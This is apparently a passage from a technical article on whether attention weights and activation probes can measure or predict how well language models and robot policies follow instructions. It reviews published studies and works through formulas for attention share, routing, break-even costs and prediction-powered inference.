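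Those 100 prompts would be hard to find, because a prompt whose responses all pass or all fail provides no success-failure pairs. In the five agent datasets, only 22 to 41% of the tasks had both outcomes. At those rates, a researcher would have to grade ten responses to each of roughly 250 to 460 prompts, or 2,500 to 4,600 responses per model. Even this is optimistic, because a prompt with nine passes and one failure provides only 9 pairs, compared with 25 for an even split.

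## Attention readings, and robot trials that compare them with probes

Unlike a probe, attention share needs no graded responses and no training for each new model. A researcher only has to mark the instruction's words and average the attention weights on them.

Let A be the weight that head h in layer l gives to token j while the model processes token t, and let C be the set of the instruction's tokens. Over L layers, H heads and T processed tokens,

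$$\text{attention share} = \frac{1}{LHT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in C}A^{(l,h)}_{t,j}.$$

Suppose a tiny model has two layers with two heads each and has written two words. The table gives the total attention weight that each head put on the instruction "no commas" at each word. The first cell, for instance, is the sum of 0.07 on "no" and 0.03 on "commas".

| Head | At the first word | At the second word |
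|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The eight entries sum to 0.96, so the attention share is 0.96/8 = 0.12. A single head contributes almost three-quarters of it. For a pre-generation reading, T is 1, and the average covers only the last token of the prompt.

Two models with the same share could follow very different proportions of their instructions, even though the formula is the same for every model and always gives a number between 0 and 1. This would violate Prentice's condition.

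The share also depends on how much other text there is, because each head's weights add up to 1. If a head spread its weight evenly, an instruction of 10 tokens would get 0.05 in a context of 200 tokens and 0.01 in a context of 1,000. The share would fall as a response grew longer, even if the model kept following the instruction perfectly.

### Attention as an explanation

Researchers were debating what attention weights mean before today's chatbots existed. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the weights show which input words matter for a model's prediction. The weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much the output would change if an input word changed slightly. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention patterns that led to equivalent predictions.

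Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. In one of their four tests, they replaced the learned weights with equal ones to check whether attention matters for the task at all. In another, they trained a complete model to use misleading weights. They could train such models, but the misleading weights did poorly when they transferred them to a simple diagnostic model, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful.

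*The elephant in the interpretability room*, a follow-up from 2020, questions the premise of the dispute by pointing out that both sides wanted to know which input words were most important, and that other techniques, called saliency methods, exist for exactly that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

The most important point for measuring adherence is that different attention patterns can produce equivalent predictions. If two patterns lead to the same text, adherence is the same, but the instruction's share of attention may differ. This can easily happen in a model with many layers, because early layers can copy an instruction's content into later tokens. A head that reads those tokens uses the instruction without adding to its share.

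A large attention weight can also have little effect, because a head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token, and some of these vectors hardly influence the next word. Suppose an instruction token has a weight of 0.30 and its vector changes the next word's score by 0.1 per unit of weight, while a topic word has a weight of 0.05 and its vector changes the score by 2.0 per unit. The instruction contributes 0.03 and the topic word 0.10, although the instruction got six times as much attention.

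Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured such contributions instead of raw weights. For one head, the contribution of token t to the score of the predicted next word y is

$$A_{p,t}\,(v_t W_O)\cdot w_y,$$

where p is the position being read, vₜ is the token's value vector, W_O converts the head's output into the form that later layers use, and w_y is the direction in the activations that makes word y more likely. Adding this up over an instruction's tokens and all heads gives the instruction's total direct contribution through attention.

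Zeng applied this measure to Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts with two contradictory constraints, such as writing at least 10 sentences and writing fewer than 5. When the system prompt set one constraint and the user set the other, the system prompt's share of the contribution was at least as large as the user's in only 6.5% of cases. When the user set both constraints but presented one as backed by most professionals, that constraint's share was at least as large as the other's in 71% of cases. This difference between the two groups of prompts fits earlier findings that models obey social cues more readily than system prompts, but it doesn't show that the measure can identify which individual responses comply.

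Zeng's shares can also mislead, because contributions may be negative. If the system prompt contributes +1 to the chosen word and the user's instruction contributes −3, dividing each by their sum of −2 gives shares of −0.5 and 1.5. The user's instruction then appears to dominate, although only the system prompt made a positive contribution.

### Raising attention to an instruction

Whatever attention weights explain, changing them changes what a model writes. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced SpotLight, which raises attention to an instruction that the user has marked. Each time the model processes a token, SpotLight computes the instruction's share ψ in every head. If ψ is below a target of 0.1, it multiplies the weights on the instruction by 0.1/ψ and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The new share is

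$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.1}{1-\psi+0.1}.$$

For a head with a share of 0.02, the factor is 5. The instruction's part grows to 0.10 and the rest stays at 0.98, so the new share is 0.10/1.08, or about 0.093. SpotLight does not change heads whose share is already 0.1 or above.

SpotLight raised prompt-level accuracy on a reworked version of IFEval by 5 to 11 percentage points in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In five-turn conversations, it cut the average drop in accuracy from 18.2% to 9.3%. It did not improve compliance with constraints such as being helpful or supportive, and an extreme target made the output incoherent.

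SpotLight's IFEval gains start from a surprisingly low baseline. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the tasks. On the rewritten prompts, Qwen2.5-72B followed 61% of instructions without SpotLight and 67% with it. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) report 90.8% for the same model on IFEval in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. Part of SpotLight's gain may therefore come from offsetting a difficulty the rewriting introduced.

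Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They treat a model as a system that applies rules, where some rules come from the instruction and compete with others from the rest of the prompt. Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, all with equal attention. Adding a constant B to the instruction's raw attention scores multiplies its weights by e^B before rescaling. Each instruction rule then gets a weight of

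$$\frac{e^B}{m e^B + k},$$

and each competing rule gets 1/(me^B + k). With one instruction rule and three competitors, all four start at 0.25. A boost of B = 2.2 makes e^B about 9, so the instruction rule rises to 0.75 and each competitor falls to about 0.08. According to the theory, a competing rule would now have to push about three times as hard to override the instruction.

The competing text may include information the model needs, such as the user's question, so too strong a boost makes the answer less relevant. Guardieiro and colleagues' own method, InstaBoost, adds the same constant in every head. On 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B, including persona, toxicity and question answering, it matched or outperformed SpotLight and the other methods they tried.

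The theory gives a reason to raise attention, but it also implies that attention share is an incomplete measure. Whether the model obeys depends on the instruction's weight and the strength of the competing rules, and attention share contains no information about the strength of those rules.

### Attention in successes and failures

An experiment that raises attention and improves adherence shows that attention can affect adherence. It doesn't show that responses with more attention are more likely to comply, because prompts may differ in how much attention they need:

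| Prompt | Share needed | Actual share | Result | Result with the share doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.03 | Pass | Pass |
| Hard | 0.15 | 0.10 | Fail | Pass |

Doubling the attention share turns the failure into a success. Without this intervention, however, the response with the higher share is the one that fails, so grading the two responses by their share would rank them in the wrong order. A method like SpotLight would make the share even less informative, because it raises the share in every head to at least 0.091 whether or not the response complies.

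To find out whether attention measures adherence, we need to compare its natural values in successes and failures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Thinking Fails*, a study of why written reasoning often makes models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, for example, asking Llama-3-8B to reason first lowered the share of instructions it followed from 75.2% to 59.0%. The researchers ran each prompt with and without reasoning and measured the average attention weight per constraint token while the model wrote its final answer.

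Attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention fell further on prompts where reasoning reduced adherence than on those where it improved adherence, especially in the early and middle layers. Li and colleagues conclude that low attention to the constraints predicts failures caused by reasoning.

This is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show how often attention would identify the right response. The general drop can also be explained by length, because reasoning adds many tokens to the context and each token then gets less weight on average. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) suggests that this dilution makes models worse at following instructions, since their adherence fell after longer reasoning. But Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and adherence, which they should have found if length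 alone drove both attention and adherence.

Qi and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. They took problems a model had solved, wrote constraints that its successful answer already satisfied, and asked the model to solve the problems again with those constraints. Even strong models then failed some of the problems. On maths problems, models attended more to the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the response.

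Their measure corrects for context length. For each head, they find the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of the attention weight, then divide the constraints' share of that set by their share of the whole context. If 1 of the 4 tokens in the set belongs to a constraint and constraints make up 10% of the context, the result is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5.

The two results don't contradict each other, because Qi and colleagues count a response as a success when it solves the maths problem. In a related test with required keywords, models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Many of the failed responses probably followed the constraints but got the maths wrong. High attention to the constraints in those responses would fit Guardieiro and colleagues' warning that too much emphasis on an instruction makes a model neglect the task, but it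 is weak evidence about adherence.

Rana (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. He put 2,500 questions to Qwen2.5-7B, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told the model not to use that word. One prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". A program then searched each answer for the forbidden word. With greedy decoding, the model broke the rule on 624 prompts and followed it on 1,876.

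Rana measured attention at the point where the model is about to write its answer. On the prompts where the forbidden word was most tempting, the average weights were almost identical in failures and successes:

| Part of the prompt | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word, in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. As a predictor of failure, this pattern has a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, slightly below chance. The first version of Rana's paper omitted the figure for successes, and the revised version lists this omission among the errors it corrects.

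Comparing the forbidden word's probability with and without the instruction did somewhat better. The instruction raised that probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes, so treating a rise as a sign of failure gives a balanced accuracy of 57%. Rana recommends monitoring probabilities instead of attention. In this task, however, the whole answer is one word long, so the forbidden word's probability nearly gives the grade in advance. It would be less informative about a word that might appear anywhere in a two-page letter.

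Rana also checked which activations carry the instruction's effect by replacing some with activations from a run without the instruction. Replacing the entire last-layer activation raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average when the model had complied. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10 on average. Much of what separates success from failure must therefore lie outside any single layer's attention at that position.

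### What averages over heads can hide

Rana's weights are averages over all heads, which could miss a signal in a few of them. For example, a model might have 1,000 heads, of which 50 enforce instructions. If those 50 raise their attention to the instruction from 0.10 to 0.40 whenever the model complies, the average over all heads rises by only 0.015. Ordinary variation in the other 950 heads could easily hide this increase.

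Some heads do seem to specialise. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models text and an image that supported different answers, and instructed the models which of the two to use. Blocking only 5% of the heads they had identified as important made the models much worse at following the instruction, without harming their general abilities. Amplifying such heads corrected up to about 60% of the failures.

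An attention share limited to the right heads might therefore work better than the usual average. But finding those heads requires examples with known correct outcomes, so the share would lose its main advantage. A share built from heads that separate graded successes from failures is effectively a probe that reads attention weights, and it needs the same surface baselines and tests on new instruction types as any other probe.

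### Probes and attention in robot trials

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe and an attention reading with the graded success of simulated robots. It studies OpenWAM, a world action model, which predicts both the next video frames and the robot's movements. Such models often ignore the instruction. If a robot was trained on demonstrations in which a scene usually had one sensible task, it may pick up the red cup even when the user asks for the green one.

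The researchers compared the original model with a version they had retrained on pairs of demonstrations that start from the same scene but follow different instructions. Each model attempted 36 instructions across 15 scenes, 20 times per instruction, for 1,440 trials in total. A program counted a trial as a success if the robot grasped the requested object and held it steadily. The original model succeeded in 7.2% of its trials and the retrained one in 44.9%.

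For each small patch of the first camera image, taken before the robot moves, the probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the patch belongs to the requested object or to another candidate. Ji and colleagues trained such probes at 270 places in the model. An instruction's probe score is their average accuracy, weighting the requested object and the others equally.

This design has a good built-in control. The researchers use the same image with several instructions, so a patch of the green cup is a correct answer under one instruction and a wrong one under another. A probe that uses only the image would score exactly 50% on average. The score averaged 51% for the original model and 66% for the retrained one.

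However, like the directions that Stolfo and colleagues computed, the score reflects how the model represents the request, not whether the model will act on it. The probes were given no information about whether a trial succeeded. To compute the score, researchers also need to know where the requested object is so they can check the probe's predictions. A simulator supplies that information, but most text instructions have no equivalent.

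To relate the scores to success, Ji and colleagues fitted the model

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 m,$$

where p is the chance of success, z is the instruction's probe score in standard deviations, and m is 1 for the retrained model and 0 for the original. The term with m absorbs the overall difference between the two models, so β₁ describes how success varies with the score once that difference is accounted for.

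An increase of one standard deviation in probe accuracy, about 10 points, multiplied the odds of success by 2.96. For an instruction that succeeds 20% of the time, this raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.74, which is a success rate of about 43%. The effect is large but very uncertain. The p-value is 0.045, and the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.03, which is almost no effect, to about 8.6.

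Rank correlations within each model were weaker evidence. They were 0.32 for the original model and 0.33 for the retrained one, and neither was statistically significant. Pooling both models raised the correlation to 0.52, but part of that arises because the retrained model has both higher scores and more successes. The instructions whose scores rose most after retraining also tended to improve most in success, but that correlation, 0.36, was not significant either.

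For the attention reading, Ji and colleagues measured the attention weight on the words that distinguish an instruction from the others in its scene, such as "red" and "green". They averaged it over 30 layers, 24 heads and 80 image patches. In OpenWAM, image patches attend to the instruction in a separate step, so this attention is divided among the instruction's words and not shared with the image. The researchers could take the reading for only 24 instructions, in 12 scenes, because the others had no distinguishing words.

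The correlation between this attention reading and success was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.21. A moderate positive correlation is therefore unlikely in these scenes, but a weak one remains possible.

The gap between this −0.01 and the probe's 0.52 doesn't establish that the probe is the better measure. Both figures pool the two models, but they cover different sets of instructions, and the intervals for the probe's within-model correlations, which start at −0.05 and −0.11, overlap with the attention interval. Showing that the probe is better would require computing both correlations on the same 24 instructions and testing the difference between them. Many more scenes would also help, because instructions that share a scene are not independent observations.

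A comparison of model versions is stronger evidence against attention share as a measure of adherence. If attention share measured adherence, it should rise when training makes a model better at following instructions. Ji and colleagues computed it for the retrained model above, for a version with longer training, and for a model they had trained directly to make the requested object decodable.

| Trained version | Scenes | Attention before | Attention after | Typical change per scene |
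|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, trial scenes | 12 | 0.147% | 0.138% | +5% (not significant) |
| Retrained model, larger set | 255 | 0.161% | 0.143% | +1% (not significant) |
| Longer training, larger set | 255 | 0.161% | 0.112% | −21% |
| Trained for decodability, other scenes | 132 | 11.163% | 11.296% | +17% |

In the trial scenes, attention share showed no clear change between two models whose success rates differ by almost 38 points. With longer training, attention share fell by about a fifth, although average probe accuracy on the larger set of scenes had risen from 51.5% to 77.5%. The direction of a change can also depend on the type of average. In the first two rows, the plain average went down, but the typical change, which is a geometric mean of the ratios in individual scenes, is slightly positive.

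Ji and colleagues also tried a more specific reading, which measures whether patches of the requested object attend more to the distinguishing words than patches of the other objects do. This preference increased in all four comparisons, so it may help distinguish versions of a model. But across individual instructions, its correlation with success was −0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.26. The reading also requires knowing which object is correct.

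All of these attention readings average over heads, so they could have missed a few specialised heads like those Zhang and colleagues found. They also come from observation alone, and shifting attention might still make the robots follow instructions better, as SpotLight did for text models.

### Corrections that robots attend to and ignore

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between attention and behaviour in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. They studied instructions about how to do a task, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end".

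The researchers collected failed attempts by five models in a simulator, and another AI model wrote a short correction for each failure. They repeated each attempt from the same starting position with the correction added to the instruction. For comparison, they repeated it with an inverted correction, such as "left" instead of "right", and with the original instruction but a new random seed. They also measured how much attention the correction received relative to the task instruction.

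| Model | Attention ratio | Success with correction | Success with inverted correction | Success with a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | 1.03 | 6.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| π₀ | 0.91 | 17.3% | 11.3% | 36.1% |
| QwenGR00T | 0.72 | 8.5% | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 0.70 | 13.0% | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| InstructVLA | 0.41 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 11.9% |

If the models used the corrections, correct ones should have helped more than inverted ones. The difference was not statistically significant in any model, including the two that gave the correction about as much attention as the task. Those two had the largest differences in the expected direction, but LangForce's amounted to about four of its 84 attempts. In all five models, retrying with a new seed worked better than adding a correction.

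The ratio does not measure how much total attention either text received. A correction can match the task instruction in attention because the model largely ignores both. This is plausible here, since these models can often guess the task from the scene. Success is also an imperfect measure of adherence in this experiment, because a robot can move left as told and still drop the carrot.

Park and colleagues therefore checked the movements themselves. They compared each robot's path under the correction with its path under the inverted version, and counted how often the first went further in the direction the correction specified. The original models scored about 53%, where chance is 50%, so they barely followed the corrections even though they had attended to them. After the researchers retrained the models with instructions that described each stage of a movement, the figure rose to about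 84%.

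## Predicting success before generation, and what it saves

A reading that is less accurate than output grading could still be worth using if it takes much less compute. A pre-generation reading takes one pass of the prompt through the model and a few thousand multiplications for the probe. Output grading requires generating a full response, which takes a further pass for every token, and then checking it.

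### Answering only when confident

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used a probe's prediction in place of the model's output, but only when the probe's confidence was high. Most of their tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Llama-3.1-8B normally writes an explanation before it names a class. The probe predicts that class from the activation at the last prompt token in the 18th of the model's 32 layers.

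After training the probe, Ashok and May run it on held-out prompts and look for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions above it are right. On a new prompt, the system returns the probe's prediction if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the probe defers, and the model writes its response as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the probe always defers. Suppose 1,000 held-out prompts gave these results:

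| Threshold | Predictions above it | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 516 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 364 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 190 | 95% |

Of these four thresholds, the rule picks 0.8. The probe then answers about 40% of new prompts and leaves the rest to the model.

The procedure adapts conformal prediction, a family of methods that can guarantee an error rate when new data come from the same source as the held-out data. That guarantee doesn't fully apply here, because standard conformal prediction limits errors over all prompts, whereas this rule only requires 90% accuracy among the held-out prompts above the threshold. Accuracy on new prompts can also fall short, because searching for the lowest threshold that meets the target favours thresholds that did so by luck.

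Across 27 classification datasets, the method cut the number of passes through the model by 65% on average, though by only 4.7% on the worst dataset. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points and rose slightly on average, because the model was often wrong on the prompts where the probe mispredicted its answer. When Ashok and May tested probes on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets left out of training, the method cut passes by 81% on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

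These savings apply only when the user wants just the class. Someone who asks for a résumé still needs the résumé, even if a probe correctly predicts that it would follow the instructions.

Ashok and May also tested whether the probe could predict compliance with two format instructions, exactly three numbered bullet points and JSON with certain fields, on questions from three datasets. Compliance with the JSON instruction was harder to predict. The probe made predictions for at least 8% of prompts on two of the datasets and deferred on every prompt in the third. Its JSON predictions were right at least 84% of the time, but missed the 90% target on the worst dataset. Even 90% accuracy would mean little if the model produced the required JSON 90% of the time, because always predicting success would be equally accurate.

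Other behaviours were easier to predict. For 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probe confidently predicted whether the model would refuse, and it was right more than 90% of the time. Ashok and May report that probes do worse on prompts with longer outputs, but the correlation is only −0.06.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* keeps the 65% average. Its abstract also reports that an early warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking (prompting a model into ignoring its safety training) by 91%. The abstract lists instruction-following failures among the things the probes can detect in advance, but gives no comparable figure.

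### Forecasting correct answers

Ashok and May's probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had more success with maths and programming problems. They measured correctness rather than adherence to instructions, and a correct solution can still break a word limit. But their results show how accurate such forecasts can be and how much money they save.

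The researchers varied how much reasoning the model GPT-OSS-20B wrote before answering. They counted a maths problem as solved if the most common of five sampled answers was right. The last four columns give the AUROC for predicting, before generation, whether the model would solve a problem.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words in the prompt | Prompt length |
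|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe predicted success less well as the model improved, and its lead over the classifier that uses only the prompt's words shrank from 0.10 to 0.06. But both surface baselines declined too, so the outcome had probably become harder to predict. When the model reasons at length, more happens between the probe's reading and the answer, and the model may correct mistakes it would have made at low effort.

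Lugoloobi and colleagues think the information is still present but in a form a linear probe can't use, since a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. However, the network isn't reliably better than the linear probe. It did worse at medium effort. On another set of competition problems, where the task was to predict the share of correct answers at high effort, its rank correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

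Visible features sometimes predict success better than the activations do. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, question length reached an AUROC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) found a similarly narrow margin, in the probe's favor, when predicting how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe reached about 0.76 and a fitted measure of the model's uncertainty 0.73, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.07 to 0.14.

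One proposal for making such forecasts more robust is to choose features by their causal role in the model's behaviour. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports that internal features with a distinctive causal role best predicted correctness on unfamiliar kinds of data. Its tasks include instruction-following.

Reasoning also makes it harder to predict whether a model will follow instructions. Senthil Kumar compared answers with and without written reasoning and found that the verdict changed on even more IFEval prompts in four other sizes of Qwen3 than in Qwen3-14B, up to 20%. Reasoning tended to help with constraints that require counting or organising the whole response, and to hurt with those that depend on exact local form, such as a ban on commas. If a developer trained a probe on grades from one mode, many of the labels would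 therefore be wrong for the other.

### Sending each problem to the cheapest adequate model

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts for routing, which means choosing a model for each problem. For every candidate model i, a probe estimates the chance of success p̂ᵢ, and the router picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i - \lambda c_i,$$

where cᵢ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.1, and a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one 1. On a hard problem with estimated chances of 0.80 and 0.95, the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the router picks the expensive model. On an easy one with chances of 0.97 and 0.98, they are 0.96 and 0.88, and it picks the cheap one.

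On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, it matched that model's 93.3% accuracy. The paper reports a 37% saving there, but its dollar figures, $1.15 for the router and $1.75 for the model, give 34%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the router selected a small maths model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 from GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. Comparing the models' average scores would have led to the same choice without a probe.

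The savings also exclude the work of labeling data for the probes. The MATH probes used 7,500 training and validation problems with five graded responses each, or 37,500 responses at each effort level of GPT-OSS-20B. A 70% saving on five responses is equivalent to 3.5 responses per problem. The router would therefore have to handle about 10,700 problems to offset the high-effort labels alone, and the test set had 5,000. A developer who had already graded those responses for another reason would save from the start.

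### Planned and actual length

If one could predict a response's length from an internal signal, one could also forecast whether it would follow a length instruction by comparing the predicted length with the limit.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, looked for such a plan in Qwen2.5-7B by predicting the response's final length from the activation at its first token. The correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around the tenth. It was highest in a version of the model they had trained to follow length instructions. At the last token, when the text was complete, its length could be read from the second layer onwards.

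A high correlation at the first token doesn't show that the model's plan can reveal violations. The prompt states the required length, so a probe that merely decoded that number would also correlate with the actual length if the model roughly complied, yet it would predict perfect adherence every time. To be useful for detecting violations, a probe would have to predict the actual length better than the requested length does.

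Information about length also doesn't guarantee adherence. In another experiment, *LARFT* trained models only to count the words in their own responses. Scores on a length benchmark barely changed, going from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. Combining the counting practice with reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 3.9 points over reinforcement learning alone.

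In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used a probe at the last prompt token to predict response length before generation began. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average. Always guessing the median length was off by 59, and a predictor given only the prompt's length and words was off by 50, so visible features accounted for about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess.

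Much of the remaining error comes from randomness in sampling. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt, the median length of nine of them missed the length of the tenth by 35 tokens on average, and a prediction from the prompt alone could not do much better. An error of 42 tokens is about 30 English words, which is small enough to tell a 100-word reply from a 300-word one but too large to check a 100-word limit when the reply will have 95 or 105 words.

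Such errors matter less when planning a server's workload, where rough forecasts can help group responses of similar length. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reuses the model's activations to predict length, which avoids the extra computation of running a separate predictor.

### What a verdict costs

The amount that predicting adherence could save depends on the price of the generation or grading it replaces. Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated generation costs using the rates of the hosting company Fireworks AI. Five high-effort responses to each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems cost $2.40 in total, or 0.036 cents per response. On AIME 2025, where the reasoning is much longer, the same model's responses cost 1.2 cents each. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) estimate in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* that a verdict from a model judge costs cents,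 while an expert review in medicine, law or finance costs several dollars. The table assumes 1 cent for a model judge's verdict and $3 for an expert review.

| Item | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Generating answers to school maths problems | $0.36 |
| Generating long reasoning and answers | $11.67 |
| Checking by program | almost nothing |
| Checking by model judge | $10 |
| Checking by expert | $3,000 |

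At these prices, generating responses to all 541 IFEval prompts would cost between 20 cents with short answers and $6.30 with long reasoning. Grading them with programs costs almost nothing, so even a perfect probe could save no more than the cost of generation on each run. If building the probe took $400 of an engineer's time, that saving would cover it after about 2,000 runs with short answers, or about 60 with long reasoning.

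The stakes are higher when a judge or an expert does the grading, but so is the cost of training the probe. Let c be the cost of generating and grading one response, T the number of graded responses needed to train and calibrate the probe, and a the share of prompts on which it is confident enough to give a verdict. The prompt has to pass through the model in any case, so the reading itself adds almost nothing. Over M prompts, the probe saves aMc and its labels cost Tc, so it pays for itself when

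$$M > \frac{T}{a}.$$

The break-even point doesn't depend on the price of grading, because each training label costs as much as each verdict the probe later replaces. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. With 1,000 examples, a probe that makes confident predictions on 37% of prompts, their average for multiple-choice questions, breaks even after about 2,700 prompts. At the 8% they found on the JSON task, it breaks even after 12,500.

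That calculation covers one instruction type and one model. Since probes transfer poorly to new types, a test with IFEval's 25 types could need 25,000 labels for each model. Labeling would cost about $9 with short answers graded by programs, about $260 with a judge and $75,000 with experts. A new version of the model may require a new set of labels.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes similar break-even calculations for mixing human and automatic grading on multiple-choice benchmarks. It presents them as analytical guidance because real prices vary and the automatic grader's behaviour may change.

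In an application, skipping generation saves even less, because the user needs the text. If a probe predicts success, the system can skip the judge but must still generate the response. It can skip both if the probe predicts failure and the system then tries another prompt or model. Suppose a model follows a checkable instruction 90% of the time. Generating 1,000 responses, checking them by program and retrying the failures once takes 1,100 responses. A perfect forecast would avoid generating the 100 failed responses, saving 9%. Any real probe would miss some failures and reject some prompts that would have succeeded.

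Predicting success this way also requires access to the model's activations. Anyone can get them from an open-weight model by running it on their own hardware. When a model is available only through a paid service, usually only the developer can get them, and outside evaluators have to work with the text.

Skipping generation is therefore worthwhile only when the evaluator runs the same few instruction types many times on the same model, and grading is expensive or responses are very long. The evaluator must also be able to accept that about one verdict in ten will be wrong.

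### Grading a sample and correcting the average

An evaluator who needs only the average pass rate can use prediction-powered inference. The evaluator runs a low-compute predictor on every prompt, grades only a random sample of responses, and uses the predictions to reduce the sample's random error.

With n graded prompts and N ungraded ones, let Ȳ be the pass rate in the graded sample, and let S̄ₙ and S̄_N be the average probe scores on the graded and the ungraded prompts. The estimate of the overall pass rate is

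$$\hat p = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar S_N - \bar S_n).$$

Suppose 70% of the graded responses pass, and the probe's average score is 0.62 on the graded prompts and 0.58 on the others. The graded prompts were apparently slightly easier than the rest, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 66%. Over many random samples, the correction averages zero. A bad probe therefore makes the estimate less precise but, for a fixed λ, doesn't bias it.

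The graded and ungraded prompts are separate random draws, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda S)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N}.$$

With many ungraded prompts, the second term vanishes. If σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the grades and the scores, and ρ is the correlation between them, the first term is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_S + \lambda^2\sigma_S^2}{n}.$$

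Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = ρσ_Y/σ_S, and substituting this leaves

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

Grading m responses without a probe gives a variance of σ_Y²/m. Grading n responses with a probe gives the same variance when n = (1 − ρ²)m, so the evaluator can replace 1,000 graded responses with 750 if ρ is 0.5, or 360 if ρ is 0.8.

When ungraded prompts are limited, the formula uses ρ² × N/(n + N) instead of ρ². In a simulation by Merad and colleagues, 500 human labels combined with 1,000 automatic scores at a correlation of 0.9 were about as precise as 1,100 human labels. The formula gives 1,087. With unlimited scores, the same 500 labels would have been about as precise as 2,600.

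A pre-generation probe has an advantage over a judge here, because the ungraded prompts need no responses at all. But its correlation with the grades may be low. Studies of probes usually report AUROC, which one can convert if the scores of successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. If the curves' centres are d standard deviations apart and the pass rate is p,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \frac{1}{p(1-p)}},$$

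where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows how many graded responses would then do the work of 1,000.

| AUROC | Needed at a 50% pass rate | Needed at a 95% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 940 | 988 |
| 0.77 | 786 | 951 |
| 0.88 | 592 | 884 |
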